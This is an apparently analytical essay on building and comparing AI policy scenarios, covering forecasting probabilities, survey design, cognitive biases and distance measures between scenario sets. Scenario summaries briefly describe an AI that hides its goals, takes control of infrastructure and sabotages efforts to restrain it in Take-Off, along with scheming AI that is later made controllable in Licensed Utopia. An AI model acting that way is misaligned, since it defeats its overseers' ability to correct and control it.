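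*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, explains how to find a ghost scenario. At the Finnish food company Fazer, planners interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions that the managers all agreed the business held. At Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, planners surveyed and interviewed executives, most of whom expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting jobs. The planners put opposing claims on cards, such as AI creating skilled jobs and AI displacing workers on a large scale, and asked groups to map events that could lead to each by 2040. Unum ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives.

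Unum's scenarios also varied how far the government would intervene in the labour market. Government policy is an outside uncertainty for a company, so a company needs scenarios that include it. The Government Office for Science suggested in 2023 that businesses might use its policy-off scenarios, but a business that does so should add British policy to them.

A ghost scenario often contains hopes as well as forecasts. Ramirez and colleagues mention wishful thinking as one source of assumptions worth challenging. A department that has promised savings from AI, for example, will find Augmented Growth easier to believe than Slow Burn. The evidence for the method comes from people with an interest in it, since two of the four authors work for Fazer and Unum and the other two direct scenario programmes at Oxford. Still, writing down a strategy's assumptions takes little effort, and an organisation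 can judge for itself whether the list is surprising.

### Whether a scenario set can be neutral

The case for neutral scenarios is strongest in government, because civil servants have to serve ministers of different parties. If they built a set around one party's idea of a good future, a minister from another party would have good reason to discard it. A neutral set also lets people agree on what might happen before they argue about what they want, so they can tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

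The opposing argument is that the audit requires choices that evidence doesn't settle. Particular people write scenarios for a particular sponsor, usually against a deadline. Leaving out good futures favours caution, while including one makes inaction easier to defend. On this view, calling the result neutral makes the choice harder to notice, so the writers should declare their values instead. The Centre for Future Generations partly does this by acknowledging that judgements of plausibility and relevance vary with people's perspectives.

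The critics are right about how teams select scenarios, but teams can describe scenarios much more neutrally than they select them. A writer can report that half of displaced workers find new jobs without calling the result strong or weak. The policy-off rule is worth keeping because it stops officials from writing their minister's preferred policy into the baseline. It would work better if teams listed the British actions that each scenario assumes.

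Declaring values has limits too. The centre said it had left out harmless open models, but a reader who thinks those models matter still has no scenario to use. AI 2040 is openly a normative scenario, yet attentive readers still struggled to tell which parts were hopes and which were predictions. Where a disputed judgement could change whether a policy succeeds, a second version of the scenario is more useful than a declaration. Someone who holds the opposing view should write it, because a critic of open models is unlikely to make the best case for them.

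## Whether to attach probabilities, and what scenarios do to judgement

Most people who read a scenario set want to know which scenario is most likely. The Government Office for Science treats that question as outside the scope of its 2026 report. It argues that AI involves deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and that calculating probabilities cannot resolve this. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead to it.

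Both sets contain judgements about likelihood anyway. The centre discarded combinations it found implausible. The British office says AI will "likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, and that commercial and security pressures drive rapid adoption "in most futures". "Most futures" could mean three of the five scenarios the office chose to write, but many readers will take it to mean "probably".

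In its appendix, the centre also estimated how AI would score at the end of 2025 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, under each scenario. Its estimate for Take-off, its fastest scenario, was 1.21, the same as the median prediction on the forecasting site Metaculus. By this measure, forecasters expected AI to start out on the fastest path in the set, which a policymaker would probably want to know.

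### The climate dispute of 2001

Climate researchers argued about the same question in the journal *Nature*, a year after the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued for probabilities, saying that governments had to know how likely warming was before they could decide what to do about it.

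Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had helped write the scenarios, replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*. They wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat a century of economic and political history.

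The IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Supporters of probabilities say that if experts don't provide them, decision-makers will invent their own, without the techniques that experts can use to control known biases. Opponents say that when researchers disagree about the models themselves, a probability obtained from experts may misrepresent their uncertainty.

Schneider's side has the better argument where money is involved. A department that divides its budget evenly between preparations for five scenarios is acting as if they were equally likely and equally serious, even if it never assigns probabilities. A forecast also doesn't need a long record of identical events. People give useful probabilities for elections, each of which happens only once, and others can check their accuracy over many elections.

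The opponents' best point is that the future depends on choices people haven't made yet. This matters a lot for the British scenarios, because they are policy-off, meaning they assume the British government adopts no new policy. Any probability for Take-Off would be conditional on that assumption. The office called such inaction implausible in 2023, so the probability that any of its scenarios happens exactly as written is close to zero.

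### What a set needs before it can have probabilities

The probabilities in a set of scenarios have to add up to 100%, which works only if every possible future fits exactly one scenario.

The office describes the British scenarios as "not mutually exclusive", and the real future could move from one to another. Suppose free models cause widespread disruption until 2028, as in Open Frontier, and then firms automate whole roles, as in Transformation Economy. An official who had given the two scenarios probabilities of 30% and 25% couldn't say which had come true. The set also leaves out most futures, because six axes with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations and the office wrote stories for five.

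The office's three technological trajectories would be a better basis for probabilities. In these, AI in 2030 either outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most humans at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. If the boundaries were sharper, any state of the technology would belong to exactly one trajectory. A panel could then assign a probability to each, and officials could still use the five stories to explore what each trajectory might be like.

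### How the Forecasting Research Institute asks

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get accurate predictions from people, already works with three broad classes of AI progress. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions, along with the results of a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents included economists, AI experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of exceptionally accurate predictions.

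The definitions cover what AI can do at the end of 2030, not how widely people use it. AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the work about as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid improvements in fields such as solar cells, with human assistants | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days |
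| Software | Handles about half of freelance jobs that take an expert eight hours | Handles almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | Outperforms every human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would release after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Load one in any American home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
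| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters' average probability | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |

Individual forecasts varied widely around these averages. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

The question asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030, choosing the scenario that best matched the world. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. This avoids overlap, because only one scenario can come first (unless there is a tie). It also covers every possible future, but only because the panel has to pick a scenario even when none fits well. If AI progress had stopped completely in 2026, the panel would presumably have to choose "slow", so the 38.6% for "slow" includes futures with much less progress than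 that scenario describes.

A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), argues that the survey's slow scenario is already very ambitious, and that leaving out stagnation could push people's estimates upwards. One of the institute's researchers replied that panellists understood what "best matching" meant, and that some thought the slow scenario had already happened.

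How slow the scenario looks depends on which ability the reader has in mind. The best systems of early 2026 were already close to the software abilities it describes, but the robots were further off. Readers will disagree in this way about how slow a scenario is whenever it combines several abilities.

The post also found a clear mistake. An earlier version of the question, in the institute's regular expert panel, asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario. The institute reported the average answer for rapid progress as a 23% chance that it would happen, but the answers were estimates of vote share, not probabilities. Someone who felt sure that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" should have answered 23%, even if they thought it had almost no chance of getting the most votes. The institute corrected its report in December 2025, after the blogger titotal took up the point.

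Karger and colleagues avoided this mistake by asking directly for a probability. But they also showed respondents the earlier panel's average answers, which were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid progress. The economists' average for moderate progress, 47.4%, almost matches the figure they saw, although their other two averages are more than eight points away. No comparison group answered without seeing the figures, so nobody can tell how much the figures affected the answers.

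### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

The institute also asks what would happen if a particular scenario came true. Officials can use these conditional forecasts without first agreeing on how likely the scenario is.

In the economic survey, the median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s overall, and 3.5% if AI progress was rapid. Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how fast AI would improve. Even a perfect forecast of AI capability would therefore leave most of the economic dispute unresolved. This supports the British decision to write two scenarios with the same capability score and opposite effects on jobs.

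The same approach works for dangers and benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast that American life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years after slow progress and 95 after rapid progress.

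Faster AI may account for only part of the difference between two conditional forecasts, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ in other ways too. Its governments might be racing each other, for instance, and the race could cause both the progress and some of the danger. A government that slowed AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily reduce the risk to 1%.

Forecasters' record on AI gives some reason to adjust their numbers. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 predictions that had come due by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and both underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also scored forecasts against the period after that. He found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated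 it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The economists' 14% for rapid progress therefore seems more likely to be too low than too high, though forecasters won't necessarily keep erring in the same direction.

### The arithmetic of detail

Adding an event to a scenario can never make the whole scenario more probable. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening once all the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole scenario is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of the whole scenario falls to about 11%.

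The 90% is the chance of each step given the ones before it, so it already accounts for earlier steps making later ones more likely, and that dependence is not a reason to raise the total.

AI 2027 has many more than ten steps, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that it is only one of many possible futures. But a low probability for the full story is a poor argument against its main conclusion, because the world could reach the same ending in other ways. If a story has an 11% chance, and all the other routes to its ending have a combined 30% chance, the ending has a 41% chance.

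Critics of a scenario can also misuse the multiplication of probabilities. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and suggested a 50% chance of surviving each, which gives a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2% was wrong, but using 50% for every stage is a weakness. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be well above 50%. A critic could make AI 2027, or almost any other scenario, look impossible by splitting it into twenty steps and giving each a cautious probability.

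### Why detail is persuasive

People often judge a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events, though it can't be. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), partly with professional forecasters at a 1982 conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The typical estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for both an invasion and a suspension.

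The story with both an invasion and a suspension can't be more probable than the suspension alone, since every future that contains both events also contains the suspension. It seems more probable because the invasion gives a reason for the suspension. Scenario writers constantly add causes like this so that each event makes sense, and each addition makes the story less likely even as it becomes more convincing.

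People make this error less often when they think about numbers of cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, people estimated how many men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. When asked for percentages, 65% of people gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone, but only 25% did when asked how many men out of 100. A scenario team could use this by asking experts to imagine 100 possible versions of 2030 and say in how many a given event happens.

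Splitting a possibility into parts also raises estimates of its probability. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students what share of deaths result from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When the question divided natural causes into heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers for the three added up to 73%. Similarly, a team that writes three stories about AI taking off and one about a slowdown may raise readers' estimates of a take-off just by dividing it up.

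By contrast, people tend to underestimate the likelihood of whatever a scenario set leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several branches, that figure should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. People who work with a scenario set for long enough may similarly forget how much of the future it doesn't describe.

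The wording of a question can matter even more. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cites a 2023 study in which the institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. The first median is 750,000 times the second. Surveys are a bad way to measure very small probabilities, and anyone who attaches such a number to an extreme scenario should publish the wording of the question too.

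### What scenario exercises do to experts and managers

Those experiments tested single questions, but Philip Tetlock tested whole scenario exercises with political experts, as he reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts considered the futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. They judged the probability of broad outcomes and worked through more detailed scenarios leading to each one.

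After imagining the detailed scenarios, many experts gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%. They found a plausible route to one outcome after another, and each time raised that outcome's probability without lowering the others. The most susceptible were the experts Tetlock called "foxes", who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than "hedgehogs" with one big theory. Because foxes were willing to consider alternatives, they gave too much weight to too many of them. The exercises didn't make the forecasts more accurate.

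Paul Schoemaker reached a more favourable conclusion in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). He started from a different problem, which is that people are usually too sure of their forecasts and give ranges that are too narrow. In his experiments with business students, scenarios tended to widen those ranges. He argued that scenario planning uses one bias to counteract another, because vivid stories make futures that people had dismissed feel possible.

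Tetlock's and Schoemaker's results conflict less than they seem to. If a manager gives an outcome a 2% chance and the right figure is 15%, a persuasive story about it will improve the manager's judgement by raising that estimate. The same story will lead an expert who already gives the outcome 15% to overestimate it. Many of Tetlock's foxes were presumably in the expert's position.

Other researchers have studied decisions, which are closer to what planners care about. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues report three field experiments. Experts judged an investment more favourably after using a scenario in which it did well, and less favourably if it did badly. After using several scenarios, they also came to prefer more flexible options.

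Advocates of scenario planning would hope for the shift towards flexibility. The effect of a single scenario is more worrying, because a writer's choice of scenario can change an expert's opinion of a project without giving any evidence of how likely that scenario is. For example, an adviser who wants a ministry to build data centres could show it only the Augmented Growth scenario.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf tested a different benefit in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as a gain or a loss. In their experiment, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the quality of decisions.

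The strongest evidence against scenarios concerns probabilities, while the evidence for them mostly concerns decisions. A team should therefore collect probabilities before anyone reads the scenarios, then use the scenarios to examine policies. The evidence about decisions is weaker, however. Preferring a flexible option isn't the same as choosing well, since flexibility costs money and may not be needed if the future turns out as expected.

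None of these experiments used AI scenarios, and changes in expert opinion over time can't show how such scenarios affect judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, raised their estimate of how much impact AI would have by 2040. They may have read scenarios in between, but they had also seen AI improve.

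A simple experiment could test directly how scenarios affect people's estimates. Researchers could randomly assign people to read AI 2027, the British set or nothing about AI, then ask everyone to estimate the chance that AI automates AI research by 2030. Asking again a month later would show whether any effect lasted. If AI 2027 raised the estimates and the British set didn't, governments would have a good reason to brief ministers with a set of scenarios rather than a single one.

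### Practical options

A team can leave out probabilities altogether. This suits a workshop meant to get people to consider futures they would otherwise ignore, especially if giving one scenario a high probability would end discussion of the others. The team should then avoid phrases such as "in most futures" and state that the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate how likely that kind is.

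Ranking scenarios by likelihood takes less effort than estimating their probabilities, and it works even if the scenarios don't cover every possibility. But an official can't tell from a ranking whether the first scenario is slightly more likely than the second or ten times as likely. Persuasive detail also raises a scenario's rank, so the scenarios have to be about equally specific for the comparison to be fair.

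Ranges are more informative and show how much the experts disagree. If the scenarios exclude one another and cover every possibility, the low ends of the ranges must add up to at most 100% and the high ends to at least 100%. Ranges of 40–60%, 35–50% and 30–40% are inconsistent because their low ends total 105%.

The best option for most government scenario sets is to put probabilities only on broad classes of outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a scale, devised by Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. In spring 2026, experts on average gave AI a 35% chance of ranking with electricity as a "technology of the century" by 2040. They gave 24% to the level above, which includes agriculture, and 11% to the top level, which includes the rise of humans, leaving 30% for all lower levels. None of these classes depends on a particular chain of events,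 so they avoid the problem that each added detail makes a scenario less likely.

Specific questions can supplement the classes. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of AI, wrote four scenarios for 2030 and used them to prompt separate forecasting questions. Readers get probabilities for events they can later check, and nobody has to give odds on a whole scenario. About 20 people attended the workshop, and only five or six answered each question on average, so Metaculus and FLI warn against treating the results as authoritative.

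Getting forecasts on many questions is also becoming easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) uses a group of AI models to estimate the probabilities of various catastrophes every week, and how those probabilities would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute reports that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on its general forecasting test. A scenario team could use such models for first estimates of dozens of events, then ask its human experts about the ones that would change a decision.

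## Measuring how scenarios differ and comparing sets

Scenarios in a set should differ, and readers can use published scores to check how much. The distance between two scenarios is the sum of the differences between their scores on each axis.

The Government Office for Science gave its 2026 scenarios the scores below. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries build leading AI systems and that anyone can afford to use them.

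| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

For Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the sum is:

|3 − 5| + |1 − 2| + |4 − 1| + |5 − 4| + |4 − 5| + |1 − 1| = 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8

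Two scenarios at opposite ends of every axis would be 24 points apart. The distances for all ten pairs are:

| | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 9 | 9 | 13 | 17 |
| Open Frontier | | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Augmented Growth | | | 10 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | | | | 8 |

The average is 11.6. The closest pair is Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and the furthest is Slow Burn and Take-Off.

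The British set's average of 11.6 is about four-fifths of the highest average possible for five scenarios. That maximum is below 24 because five scenarios can't all be 24 points apart. The average on one axis is highest when two scenarios are at one end and three are at the other. Six of the ten pairs are then 4 points apart and the other four pairs are level, which averages 2.4 per axis, or 14.4 over six axes.

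The office's 2023 set had five axes and an average distance of 8.8 out of 20. Without the displacement axis, the 2026 set averages 9.6 on the remaining five, so it is slightly more spread out. The comparison is rough because the office redefined some of the axes.

Small errors in the scores don't affect the average much. An annex to the 2026 report gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, while the scenario itself has a 3. Using the 2, the distance between Slow Burn and Take-Off falls to 16, but the average is still 11.6.

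### What the distances miss

A high average doesn't guarantee a varied set. Suppose a team wrote two identical scenarios that score 1 on every axis and three identical ones that score 5. The average distance would be 14.4, the highest possible, even though the set would contain only two different futures. The smallest distance between any two scenarios is therefore worth checking too. It would be 0 in that set and is 8 in the British set.

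Adding up the differences also gives every axis the same importance. Transformation Economy and Take-Off are the closest pair in the British set. Yet AI generally does what its operators intend in Transformation Economy, while in Take-Off the leading system hides its goals, controls critical infrastructure and sabotages work that might restrain it. That difference adds 3 points to the distance, the same as the difference in adoption between Slow Burn and Augmented Growth.

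A department that cares most about security could count the security axis three times. Transformation Economy and Take-Off would then be 14 points apart, and the closest pair would be Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, at 11. The closest pair therefore depends partly on a value judgement about which axes matter.

The sums also treat the steps on each scale as equal, but the office defines only the two ends of each axis, so nobody can say whether moving from 1 to 3 on capability is as big a change as moving from 3 to 5. The scores leave out whatever isn't on an axis, such as whether spending by the rich makes up for lost wages.

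### Missing combinations

The most serious gap in the 2026 set is that it has no scenario where AI is both extremely capable and fairly safe. Only Take-Off has the top score for capability, and it has the lowest possible score for security. The Government Office for Science's 2023 set included that combination in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. The distances between scenarios don't show this gap, and the 2026 set is more spread out than the 2023 set.

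The 2026 set comes closest to this combination in its outlook to 2040 for Transformation Economy. There the Government Office for Science considers AI that vastly outperforms experts, and warns that people would probably lose influence "even if systems remain secure", because they would hand over more and more decisions. That problem deserves its own scenario, because an official who reads only Take-Off could conclude that extremely capable AI is dangerous only when it disobeys.

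Readers can look for such gaps by taking the axes two at a time. If scores of 4 and 5 count as high and 1 and 2 as low, each pair of axes has four combinations of high and low. Six axes make 15 pairs and therefore 60 combinations, of which the British set includes 34.

Some of the other 26 are missing for good reason. It is hard to see how AI could replace large numbers of workers if few employers used it much. But one extra scenario could fill ten of the gaps. In it, AI would be extremely capable, secure and available to everyone, and countries would cooperate closely, but adoption and job losses would be low. It would need a reason why people used such good technology so little, perhaps that organisations were slow to change.

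### Selecting scenarios for diversity

Distances and gaps are useful once somebody has written the scenarios. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, describe a program that generates scenarios and makes sure they differ as it does so. It works in four steps:

1. The analyst lists the actors, what each one wants, what each can do, and what has to be true before each event can happen.
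2. The analyst chooses the "drivers", which are the uncertainties that distinguish one scenario from another, and states how the organisation expects them to turn out.
3. The analyst sets the maximum number of events in a story.
4. The program searches for connected stories in which the actors have reasons for what they do, something the organisation cares about changes, and the drivers don't all turn out as expected. It returns one story for each different outcome that it can reach.

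An outcome here means the final values of all the drivers. If two stories end with the same values, the program treats them as one scenario, even if events happen in a different order.

Abdelwahed and colleagues tried this on possible wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. Six countries form 15 pairs, and each pair could end up at war or at peace, which gives 32,768 possible outcomes. With a limit of five events, the program reached eight of these outcomes, and five different pairs went to war in at least one of them. Three of those five pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario had fought by then.

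That is a good result, but Abdelwahed and colleagues chose the six countries after those wars had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration, not a separate test. In a second study, on shipping routes, the program missed the factory stoppages in Europe in January 2024, which happened because ships were avoiding the Red Sea. It missed them because a stoppage takes more than five events in their model. The limit on events therefore partly determines how varied the set is. In the study of wars, the program found five outcomes with a limit of four events and eleven with a limit of seven.

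Polyscene counts different outcomes but doesn't measure how different they are. It would count only two futures in the set with three copies of one scenario and two of another. However, it wouldn't show that Transformation Economy is more like Take-Off than Slow Burn is.

The program also deliberately leaves out the expected future. In the study of wars, the expected outcome was peace between all six countries, so no scenario ends that way. An organisation should still test its plans against the future it expects, so it would have to add that scenario itself. Nobody has yet reported using Polyscene for AI, where an analyst would first have to write down what every important company and government wants and can do.

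### The slowest scenario in three sets

The same score can mean different things in different makers' sets, because each maker uses its own scales. In the British set, a 3 for capability means AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. On the language scale that Hobbs and colleagues use for the OECD, the best systems of late 2024 were already at 3.

Readers can compare sets more reliably by asking the same four questions about each scenario: what AI can do by the end, who controls it, whether people keep it under control, and which policies the scenario assumes.

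The slowest scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations and the OECD have names that suggest much the same future. The Centre's is The Plateau, which has two endings, A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem. The OECD's is Progress Stalls. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the Centre's scenarios in full.

| | Slow Burn | The Plateau: A Bright Winter | The Plateau: Decentralised Mayhem | Progress Stalls |
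|---|---|---|---|---|
| End date | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2030 |
| What can AI do? | Write nearly all code and match a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks | Do specialised jobs well, with only modest gains in reliability and planning | Work reliably on long tasks, after a breakthrough in 2027 | Roughly what it could do in 2025 |
| Who controls it? | America has a narrow lead, and open models are catching up | A few large companies survive a crash, and open models are cheap and common | Anyone can download a powerful agent | Not specified |
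| Do people keep it under control? | Mostly, though agents sometimes delete emails or fall to hijackers | Mostly | Hackers use versions without safeguards to attack at scale | Not specified |
| Which policies? | No new British ones, but more trade controls elsewhere | International biosecurity measures | America, the EU and China ban open publication of very large models | None in particular |

Slow Burn and Progress Stalls differ most on the first question. AI in Slow Burn can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days, while in Progress Stalls the limit is about four hours. Slow Burn is much closer to the OECD's second case, Progress Slows, where the limit is two days. Among the other British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy correspond to Progress Continues, and Take-Off to Progress Accelerates. The British set has no equivalent of Progress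 Stalls.

The two sets even share some wording. In both Take-Off and Progress Accelerates, robots "can handle complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments". This shared wording makes the sets easier to use together, but it isn't independent confirmation that either is right, because Hamish Hobbs worked on both.

Only one of The Plateau's endings fits its name, though Özcan and colleagues list among the scenario's assumptions that AI's abilities "hit a hard ceiling". In A Bright Winter, the leading company uses five times as much computing power on a training run as anyone has used on a public model, and gains little. In Decentralised Mayhem, a training run on that scale succeeds. A rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and within months a research collective breaks its safeguards and hackers use the unrestricted versions for a wave of attacks. An official who wants a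 future with slow progress should use A Bright Winter alone, and anyone comparing this set with others should treat each ending as a separate scenario.

### Similar worlds with different politics

Faster scenarios can also look alike unless the reader compares who controls AI. In the Centre for Future Generations' Transformation Economy scenario, two American companies build the systems most people use. In its Big AI scenario, three American companies have about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. The two scenarios are similar if compared only on market share.

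But in Transformation Economy, the American government has a good deal of control over the companies, and other countries' access to the best systems can depend on their relations with Washington. In Silicon Blackmail, one of Big AI's endings, the companies have more power. They threaten to withdraw their services when the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, and the EU backs down. They later use the same threat against American states. A British minister planning to regulate AI would need to worry about the White House in the first future and the companies in the second.

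The question about policy matters especially to anyone borrowing a scenario. Licensed Utopia, an ending of the centre's Diplomacy scenario, contains the combination the British set lacks. In October 2029, researchers find a way to detect deception by an AI system. Six months later they can prevent AI from scheming against its operators, and they come to believe people can control even superhuman AI.

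However, the Diplomacy scenario includes British policies, so it isn't policy-off. Britain's prime minister revives the focus on safety at international AI summits, Britain organises one of them with Canada, and a global security institute opens in London. America and China agree not to let their companies release more capable models. Dozens of countries later sign a treaty that makes developers apply for licences and pay a 25% tax. An official could use the scenario's idea of extremely capable but secure AI, but would have to remove the British policies and check whether the rest still made sense.

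### A common frame from climate research

Climate researchers have less of this translating to do because many of them build on the same five background stories, the shared socio-economic pathways. Each describes how population, education, technology and the economy could develop over this century, assuming no new climate policy. Brian O'Neill and colleagues set out the stories in *The Roads Ahead* (2017), which range from a world that moves towards sustainability to one of rivalry between regions. The stories differ on two axes: how hard it would be to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to a changed climate.

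Researchers then combine a pathway with a separate target for how much extra heat the atmosphere traps by 2100, measured in watts per square metre. They use computer models to work out which policies would get that world to that target. This separates the state of society, the physical outcome and the policy, which AI scenarios usually mix together. It also makes results comparable. Keywan Riahi and colleagues reported in 2017 that none of their models could reach 2.6 watts, a level consistent with keeping warming below 2°C, in the world of regional rivalry. Several could do so in the other worlds. Because the target was the same, the difference came from the state of society.

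AI researchers could build something similar from existing material. The OECD's four cases could serve as a common capability scale, and the British scenarios could supply policy-off accounts of the economy and international relations. Anyone writing a new scenario would state which case and background it used, then list its policies separately. The two endings of The Plateau would fall into different cases.

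The main obstacle is that AI scenarios have no common measure like the watts per square metre used to compare climate scenarios. The closest is the length of task that AI can complete, but the Government Office for Science warns that this doesn't directly measure messier kinds of work or how far people adopt the technology. Two teams could therefore assume the same task length and still imagine very different AI systems.

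A common frame also passes its omissions on to every study that uses it. Any study that relied only on the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000, for example, would have included too few carbon-intensive futures. Governments would gain a lot from a shared frame for AI, but they should keep reading some scenarios that don't use it.

### When rival authors compare their views

People who write competing accounts sometimes compare them themselves. The best-known rival to *AI 2027* is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take time to adapt to new technology. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, superintelligence arrives within three years of the scenario's publication.

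In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint essay about their common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be one if companies developed and deployed it soon. Their main disagreement, on which most of the others depended, was whether AI that powerful was likely to arrive soon.

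They also agreed on a surprising amount of policy. Both sides thought that alignment was unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should be more transparent, and that governments should watch for a company secretly using AI to speed up its own research. These points of agreement are more useful to an official than a measure of the distance between two scenarios, because they identify policies that people with opposite expectations would support. A government could require transparency, for example, before the disagreement about timing is settled.

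The method depends on who takes part. Two groups can agree because they share a blind spot, and a debate between two sides encourages readers to treat every other view as a compromise between them. But someone could fully accept the forecast in AI 2027 that AI's abilities will improve very quickly and still agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that organisations will change slowly.

The 2026 British set has no scenario with that combination. A health department that added one could ask what it would do if AI became excellent at diagnosis but hospitals needed ten years to reorganise around it.

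## Using the same scenarios with experts, officials and the public

People hoped that scenarios could give different groups a common language before there was AI policy. In *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures*, Farber and Lakhtakia (2008) suggested that scenario planning could help engineers, social scientists and policymakers discuss nanotechnology together. They also hoped it would calm the public's fears about new technology, which is a different aim. A scientist who wants to reassure people and a citizen who wants to know the dangers can leave the same workshop with different ideas of its purpose.

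### Boundary objects and how to test for them

The idea of a boundary object explains how groups can share something without agreeing about it. It comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of a zoology museum founded at Berkeley in 1908. The museum's first director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to study how the environment shapes evolution. He depended on amateur collectors, hired hands, university administrators and other scientists, who all had different reasons for being involved. They worked together for decades without settling those differences.

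Star and Griesemer define a boundary object as one that is flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise. It is loosely structured when the groups use it together and more tightly structured when one group uses it alone. Maps of California are an example. Amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, while biologists' maps showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline.

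The explanation had two parts, boundary objects and standard methods. Grinnell gave collectors precise instructions for preserving and recording what they found, so scientists could use specimens from amateurs they had never met.

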